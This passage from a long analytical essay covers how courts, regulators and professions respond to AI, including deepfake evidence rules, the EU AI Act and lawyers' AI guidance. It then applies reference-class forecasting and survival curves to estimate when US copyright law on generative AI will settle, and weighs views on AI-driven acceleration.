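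Scholars disagree about whether courts need the rule. Cheng thinks existing evidence law will largely be adequate, as it was for photographs, and so do Diamantis and colleagues. The history gives their view fair support, since courts kept the requirement that a witness vouch for a photograph even after the arrival of doctored negatives and digital cameras.

Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, think this leaves too much to the jury. If the evidence on authenticity conflicts, the existing rules usually let jurors see the item and decide whether it is real, and a convincing fake may influence them even if they doubt it. Grossman and Grimm proposed that, once a challenger shows that jurors could reasonably find an item fake, the judge should admit it only if its value as proof outweighs the harm it could do. The committee considered their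 proposal in November 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025). Grimm does not seek new rules for every new technology, and in a 2007 Maryland opinion he applied the existing rules to digital pictures.

The law professor Rebecca Delfino would go further and have judges, not juries, decide whether an item is authentic, because early studies suggest that jurors cannot detect deepfakes. She said in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that the committee had dismissed her idea "out of hand". But judges may be no better at detecting deepfakes. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) questions the system's underlying assumption that the people who decide can tell real media from synthetic media, or at least know when they cannot.

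That seems the strongest reason to doubt the comparison with photographs. The old rule worked because a witness knew something about the scene that the camera could not fake. It works much less well for a recording of a conversation that only two people heard, if one of them is lying. If jurors often believe a witness because of the picture, as Cheng thinks, a good fake would help a liar just as much.

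The committee took up both drafts again in Boston on 15 October 2026, starting with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images, and Devin Norder of Meta said people could not distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both have worked on labelling AI-made media, so they know the subject well but may also favour labels as the answer. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported their warning alongside the figure of 15 judges.

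Despite the warning, neither draft has gone out for public comment since the meeting, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Judges are also divided, and Baker Botts reports that a majority of those who answered the survey favoured a rule.

Some states and foreign judicial bodies have already acted. Louisiana passed a law in 2025 that requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to check that their evidence is authentic. The Canadian Judicial Council has published guidance on applying existing evidence law to deepfakes. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) cites an Ontario judge who accepted that the technology exists but rejected unsupported claims that police had altered body-camera footage.

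Ontario also plans new rules for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that courts would presume AI-generated material inadmissible if they find that a party used it without disclosing it. If a party admits that material is AI-generated, a judge could demand details of the system, its training data and the instructions the party gave it. Ontario may have a deepfake rule before the American federal courts do, although Canada took decades longer than the United States to adopt a rule on photographs.

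### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Its draft regulated AI systems according to their use and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as those that screen job applicants. A chatbot that could write poems, computer code or medical advice did not fit this scheme well. The European Parliament and member governments therefore added separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which people can adapt to many tasks, and agreed on a text in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

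Companies that make general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

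The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from the same day, but the EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. The National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The duties the Commission proposed in 2021 will therefore start more than two years after those that legislators added because of ChatGPT.

The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. This came less than a year after a scandal in which users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of women and children and posted them on the social network X. Congress had responded to the same kind of abuse in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The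 American law covers the people who post the images and the sites that show them, while the European ban also covers the software that makes them.

### Lawyers, journalists and researchers

Lawyers needed guidance quickly because some were using AI output in court without checking it. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He applied an existing rule requiring lawyers to check what they file. By then a judge in Texas was making lawyers certify that they had verified anything an AI system had drafted. A federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed a similar rule for lawyers appearing before it but dropped it in 2024.

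The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release. The ABA had taken about four years to approve lawyers' use of email. In both cases, its ethics committee applied duties that lawyers already had. Under the AI opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's limits and check its output. They must also get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that may learn from it, and a standard sentence in the contract is not enough.

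The opinion's guidance on fees is less favorable to lawyers. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the facts for a document may charge for those 15 minutes and the time spent checking the result, but not for the hours the work used to take. The ABA had little choice, because it already required hourly bills to reflect time actually worked. Even so, this is an early case of a profession confirming a rule that could cost its members money.

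The guidance has not stopped the mistakes. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that judges were still penalising lawyers for invented cases in July 2026. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* cites a survey in which 60% of the federal judges who responded had themselves used AI for judicial work.

Newsrooms and scientific journals responded even sooner. In August 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat AI output as unvetted source material and not to use generative AI to add or remove anything in a photograph. The photograph rule was essentially the AP's old rule on altered pictures. That November, World Press Photo announced that it would accept AI-generated images in one category of its contest, but it quickly reversed the decision when photographers objected.

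*Nature* and *Science* declared in January 2023 that an AI system could not be the author of a paper, since it cannot take responsibility for the work. *Science* also banned text written by AI. It withdrew that ban in November and told authors to disclose their use of AI instead.

By 2026 some researchers were less concerned about whether AI had written a paper than about whether its authors understood it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors and reviewers to use AI under its experimental rules for 2027. Its committee worries that people can now write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference still listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in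 earlier years.

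## Whether the lags give a usable base rate for AI

Four years after ChatGPT's release, American law has still not settled whether companies may train AI models on other people's work without permission. *Reference class forecasting* is one way to estimate how long that will take. The forecaster starts with a group of similar past cases, called the reference class, and works out how often or how quickly they were resolved. She then adjusts that base rate for whatever is unusual about the present case.

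The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to explain the idea of a base rate with a story about himself. In the 1970s he was helping to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools, and his team expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague who knew about curricula how long similar teams had taken. The colleague had just given much the same estimate as everyone else, but he now recalled that about 40% of such teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished the book after eight years.

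The British government has used reference classes since 2004 to correct optimistic budgets for roads and railways. A road planner can look up hundreds of finished roads, but a forecaster of copyright law has only a handful of past technologies to compare.

### One forecast in full

Rosenblatt and Singer, and Rosenblatt's later article, measured lags of 8, 12, 17, 18, 36, 70 and 71 years for seven technologies. These technologies are the obvious reference class for predicting when US copyright law on generative AI will settle. The clock for generative AI starts at the end of 2022, so a lag of 8 years would end in 2030, 12 years in 2034 and 18 years in 2040.

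The simplest forecast is the share of past cases that had settled by the same age. One of the seven had settled within 8 years, which gives AI a 14% chance of settling by 2030. Two had settled within 12 years (29% by 2034) and four within 18 (57% by 2040). The four years already passed don't change these figures, because every lag in the list was longer than that.

A forecaster might prefer to use only the three digital cases: music files, streaming and user uploads. They resemble generative AI more closely because the companies were easy to find and copyright owners sued early. Their lags of 8, 12 and 17 years give a one in three chance of settlement by 2030, two in three by 2034, and certainty by 2040, though that last figure is not credible.

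*Laplace's rule of succession* avoids such extremes. If an event happened in *s* of *n* past cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The rule assumes that, before seeing any data, every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases, one that settled in time and one that did not. For 2030, the rule gives 2/9 (22%) with all seven cases and 2/5 (40%) with only the three digital ones.

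However, the rule pulls estimates from small samples towards 50% whatever the deadline. None of the seven technologies settled within a year, so the rule would put the chance of settlement in the first year at 1/9, or 11%. It would also give 11% for the first day. The rule is useful for avoiding forecasts of 0 or 100%, but the rise from 14% to 22% for 2030 comes from the two imaginary cases, not from new evidence about copyright.

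### Counting cases that are still open

Simple shares cannot account for censored cases. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they deal with it with a *survival curve*, which shows the share of cases still open at each age. Whenever a case ends, the researcher multiplies the current share by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not end. A censored case counts among the remaining ones until the observation of it stops.

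For example, a forecaster could treat the question of user uploads as unsettled after 21 years instead of settled after 8, because it is arguably still open.

| Age in years | Cases open just before | Cases settling | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (digital files) | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| 17 (streaming) | 6 | 1 | 71% |
| 18 (home taping) | 5 | 1 | 57% |
| 36 (photocopying) | 3 | 1 | 38% |
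| 70 (phonograph records) | 2 | 1 | 19% |
| 71 (radio) | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The number of open cases falls from four to three between 18 and 36 years because user uploads leave the count at 21 years, still unsettled. The curve gives no chance of settlement by 2030, 14% by 2034 and 43% by 2040. Leaving out user uploads would raise the last two figures to 17% and 50%. Those estimates are too high because they ignore a case that has lasted at least 21 years.

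A survival curve can also account for the time already passed. This matters with a larger reference class, such as the 12 American copyright questions from photographs to user uploads. One of them, whether radio stations owed songwriters money, was settled within a year. The AI question has already lasted longer than that, so only the other 11 are relevant. Two of those had been settled by their eighth year, still only two by their twelfth, and five by their eighteenth.

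| Reference class and method | By 2030 | By 2034 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven technologies, simple share | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| Seven technologies, Laplace's rule | 22% | 33% | 56% |
| Three digital technologies, simple share | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Three digital technologies, Laplace's rule | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Seven technologies, uploads still open | 0% | 14% | 43% |
| Eleven copyright questions open after four years | 18% | 18% | 45% |
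| The same eleven, uploads and records on the radio still open | 9% | 9% | 27% |

The two digital rows give the highest figures but deserve the least weight, because technologies that young could only have shown short lags (right truncation). In most of the other rows, the chance of settlement by 2030 is between 9% and 22%. A sensible starting estimate seems to be roughly 10 to 20% for 2030 and slightly below 50% for 2040.

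### How much the numbers can bear

Even that range looks more precise than it is. If one of seven independent cases settled within 8 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from below 1% to 58%. On these data, settlement by 2030 could be anything from very unlikely to slightly more likely than not.

The cases are not independent either. Napster built its defence on the *Sony* decision about video recorders, and the rulings on online lockers and YouTube interpreted the same statute. Disputes also ended because new ones began. According to Rosenblatt and Singer, copyright owners turned from user uploads to AI after their last bill failed, and their priorities since ChatGPT have been "All AI, All the Time". The 8-year lag for user uploads is the only one of the seven that supports settlement by 2030. If the arrival of generative AI helped keep that lag short, using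 it to forecast when AI disputes will settle is partly circular.

A new technology may not rescue AI companies in the same way. The first AI music generators for ordinary consumers appeared about 16 years after YouTube launched, and Rosenblatt and Singer think the next technology to disrupt music as much could be a long way off. They expect the industry to move on this time through lawsuits and business deals, and they make no prediction about legislation.

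The list also consists mostly of famous disputes and leaves out technologies that caused little trouble, such as the compact disc. This would badly distort a forecast for a technology that nobody has released yet, but it matters much less for generative AI, which is clearly one of the troublesome cases. More importantly, the measured disputes were mostly about music, while AI companies also face novelists, newspapers, programmers and picture agencies. Congress has usually waited for all the affected industries to agree on the wording of a bill.

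The hardest problem is defining "settled." Rosenblatt and Singer date the end of the dispute over digital files to 2011, although the entertainment industry was then backing two major bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act. Opposition from technology companies defeated both in January 2012. Because failed bills don't count, the lag stays at 12 years. But if *Cox* reopened the law on file-sharing in 2026 and user uploads are still unsettled, none of the seven cases settled within 12 years and only two did within 18. Reclassifying these two cases alone would lower the forecast for 2034 from 29% to zero and the one for 2040 from 57% to 29%.

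### Safety, liability and labour rules

In a copyright dispute, an owner with a legal right sues an identifiable company over money, and the two industries can settle with a licence. Rules on the safety of AI systems mostly protect people who have no such right and may not yet know they are at risk, so there is little reason to expect the same lags.

People who forecast safety rules often compare AI with drugs, aviation or nuclear power instead. In the United States, the timing of such rules often depended on a disaster. A bill to strengthen the 1906 drug law had been before Congress for more than four years when a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in autumn 1937. Congress passed a new law the following June. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress created a single agency for air safety two years later.

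Forecasting a rule prompted by a disaster requires estimating when the disaster might happen and how quickly legislators would respond. The lag from the disaster can be short and fairly regular, but the lag from the technology's arrival depends largely on luck. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps fits this pattern, since it followed the Grok scandal by less than a year. Much other AI regulation does not, since the EU and China both adopted general AI rules without waiting for a disaster.

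Start dates cause even more trouble here than they do for media. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but American passenger airlines had barely begun, and the aviation industry wanted federal safety rules to help it win customers. The lag is about zero if counted from the start of a mass market. Congress acted on nuclear power in 1946, four years after the first reactor ran, because the government already owned the technology. It then let one commission both promote and regulate the industry until 1975. The nuclear lag is therefore 4 years if measured to the first regulator, or 33 if measured to the first independent one.

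Arms control is a fourth possibility, for agreements between countries. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a preliminary working paper, compares AI with successful agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Dasdan judges that conditions for coordination are worse for AI on most of eight dimensions. If he is right, the weapons treaties are an optimistic reference class. But the ratings are his own qualitative judgments, and the paper gives no dates for calculating a lag.

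Liability has no single typical lag. A court can apply ordinary negligence law to a new product as soon as somebody sues, so the first legal answer may come at once. Later changes to the law can be quick or slow. Congress protected websites from liability for users' posts about a year after the web reached the public. Injured American workers waited about half a century for compensation laws, by Ogburn's count. The websites had the support of an industry, and Congress had a single alarming judgment to overturn.

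Labour rules are harder still, because the effect they respond to may not be visible at first. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. The workers keep their jobs, so employment figures don't change, even if the workers' hours, pace and bargaining power do. Existing robot statistics don't show the change either, because they count industrial robots (177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2024) but don't record which tasks the robots have taken over.

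Liu therefore divides the delay into three parts: the time until the effect is reliably visible, the time until institutions respond, and the time until help reaches the people affected. The media lags mainly cover the second part. They would probably understate the total delay for a rule on work, since a record company notices pirated records much sooner than a statistical office notices a change in warehouse tasks.

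Asking experts is an alternative to choosing a reference class. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked 29 European policymakers, academics and others about AI rules in two rounds in 2024. The panel rated the policies it most wanted, such as a larger role for citizens, as less likely to happen. It also agreed that whether AI law lasts will depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical detail, which is a reason not to treat the date of a statute as the end of a lag. But the experts rated likelihood on a five-point scale and mostly gave no dates, so their answers cannot replace a base rate. Only one or two of those who replied in each round came from industry.

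### Calendar time

The most important assumption in the forecast is that a year after 2022 is comparable to a year after 1901. Every figure so far depends on it, and people who study AI disagree sharply about it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think that AI will spread at roughly the pace institutions allow. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The two explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a more capable model affects society only after companies have built products with it, people have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have changed to fit. Each of these stages can only happen so fast. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although better equipment exists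 and the drawbacks of not using it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even AI that improved its own design could not remove such obstacles, because they lie outside the software.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. When they wrote, the research effort that AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year models became roughly 10 times cheaper to run and companies increased the computing power for running them about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore start to grow at a rate closer to AI's.

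MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of it. Their cautious scenario has AI research effort growing fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. This leaves a large margin for slow experiments, scarce laboratory equipment and ideas that become harder to find. Their weakest assumption is probably that extra thinking can make up for so much physical work, though they point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if drug trials did not.

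The two sides partly agree about institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "asymmetric" acceleration in which technology speeds up more than human decision-making, so they do not expect courts and parliaments to work ten times faster. They compare it to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. On both views, a copyright question might still take 8 or 12 years to settle, but the two sides differ over how much else would happen in that time.

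Recent forecasts of automated research show how large that difference could be. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace even the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed its development.

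The next table shows how many years' worth of progress, measured at the past rate, would occur during a lag that began at the end of 2022. It assumes that all technology speeds up tenfold on the date given.

| Start of the speed-up | During an 8-year lag | During a 12-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 8 | 12 |
| Mid-2030 | about 13 | about 53 |
| End of 2027 | 35 | 75 |

The last row is close to an upper limit, because automating AI research is not the same as automating all research, and the general speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could begin some years later. If that speed-up did begin in 2027, a rule settled in 2030 would apply to technology that was out of date by the equivalent of 35 years of progress at today's pace. For example, courts might not decide whether companies can copy books to train a model until after companies have stopped training models that way.

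Faster technological change could shorten or lengthen the measured lag. Copyright owners might drop a dispute sooner because a newer technology mattered more to them, as they did with downloads. Or each new technique might reopen the question before judges had settled the last one. The historical cases can't show which is more likely, since none of them took place during such a speed-up.

The evidence so far supports parts of both views. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That claim looks much less certain now that the AI Futures Project estimates that AI is already speeding up one leading company's research. Yet American courts took almost four years to issue their first appellate ruling on AI training, while the technology changed greatly. Narayanan and Kapoor also found the technology predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay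 about what 2026 would look like "eerily accurate", but his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, as he has conceded. Good forecasts of AI's abilities are evidently not enough to forecast how institutions will react.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong "wholesale". A forecaster who is unsure which view is right would therefore do better to make a forecast under each view and average the probabilities, weighted by how likely each view seems, than to assume a moderate speed-up that neither side expects.

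How much harm a long lag would do also depends on which side of this dispute is right. Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments have time to adapt, although according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some institutions must be ready before the acceleration starts, because afterwards there will be no time for trial and error.

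### Whether AI could speed up the law

If AI made courts and legislatures faster, past lags would overestimate how long they will take to adapt. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI will speed them up by itself. Each side in a lawsuit mainly needs to outdo the other, so when a tool makes both more productive, both produce more work.

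Curl and colleagues compare AI with the digitisation of documents, which should have made it cheaper for lawyers to search an opponent's records. But companies had far more documents once they were digital, and lawyers could raise their opponents' costs by demanding or handing over too many. Among Fortune 200 companies, the average yearly bill for large lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. These figures show that cheaper searching did not make litigation cheap, but they do not prove that digitisation caused the increase, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that good evidence is scarce.

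The number of judges is the next limit. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that AI could increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. The result might resemble what happened in American debt collection, where technology made it cheap to buy old debts and sue over them. The number of suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and some overwhelmed courts passed cases to assistants or held hearings without a judge. More judges would help, but Arbel calculates that even moving all public funding for civil legal aid to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%, and they would probably need to double it.

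Judges could use AI too, and an early report suggests that it is helping Brazilian courts resolve cases faster. American federal courts probably could not replace judges with AI, because the Constitution seems to require human judges. Private arbitrators have more freedom to use AI, but their decisions bind only the parties and set no precedent. Faster arbitration could therefore resolve many disputes over AI and copyright without changing the law.

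AI would have saved the most time in the older cases before anyone sued. Most of the wait for a first ruling on photocopiers and home taping came then, and software that finds copies and drafts complaints could have shortened it. Generative AI is already past that stage, because copyright owners sued AI companies almost immediately. The remaining steps are mostly trials, appeals and waiting for the Supreme Court, where human judges set the pace.

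Slow drafting is seldom the reason legislatures delay. Congress didn't ban record piracy until 1971, though it could have copied the ban from bills that were decades old, because it lacked a deal that broadcasters would accept. AI could shorten such delays if it made deals easier to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building negotiation tools now. Nobody has yet shown that such a tool can get an industry to give up an advantage it already has, so there is little reason for a forecast to 2030 to assume that these tools will make lags shorter than they were in the past.

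### Writing a question the data can inform

A good forecasting question about AI law specifies one legal issue, one country, the institutions whose decisions count and a deadline, so that people who disagree about AI would still agree on the result. "Will US copyright law on generative AI settle by 2030?" is a poor question because nobody in 2030 will know whether the latest change was the last.

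For example: between 1 January 2027 and 30 November 2030, will Congress or the US Supreme Court decide whether a company may train a generative AI model on copyrighted works without permission? The conditions should cover the ways in which earlier disputes ended without a clear answer:

- A tied vote in the Supreme Court does not count, since the tie over library photocopying in 1975 set no precedent.
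- A settlement does not count, however large, and neither does a refusal by the Supreme Court to hear a case.
- A bill must become law. The copyright revision that passed the House in 1931 would not have counted.
- A ruling about a tool that is not generative AI, such as Ross's legal search engine, does not count.

The past cases can give a base rate for this question if the forecaster counts the same event in them. Of the 12 American copyright questions, user uploads must be left out because Congress had already written a specific rule for them. Congress or the Supreme Court answered three of the other 11 within eight years: copyright in photographs, songwriters' pay for records, and liability for file-sharing. None of the three answers came in the first four years, so the base rate for AI is still 3 in 11, or 27%. That is higher than the 18% for settlement because an answer counts even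 if somebody changes it later.

The number of pending AI suits is a reason to raise the estimate, because more appeals make it more likely that appeals courts will disagree, and the Supreme Court is more likely to take a case when they do. The Anthropic settlement is a reason to lower it, since companies that can afford to pay may settle the best test cases before they reach the Court. Moving from 27% to 35% on these grounds would be reasonable, but moving to 80% would need much stronger evidence than a long list of lawsuits.

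For safety or labour rules, Liu offers a good test of what should count as a response. The response must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, activate a funded programme or deliver material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. A forecaster would still have to choose among the four qualifying responses, because a review can begin years before anyone's obligations change.

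Anyone who wants to know whether the law has settled can also ask whether a rule set by Congress or the Supreme Court would go unchanged for the next five years. A rule that lasts five years can still change later. The Supreme Court's *Grokster* decision on file-sharing would have passed that test in 2010, but the Court narrowed the law again in 2026.
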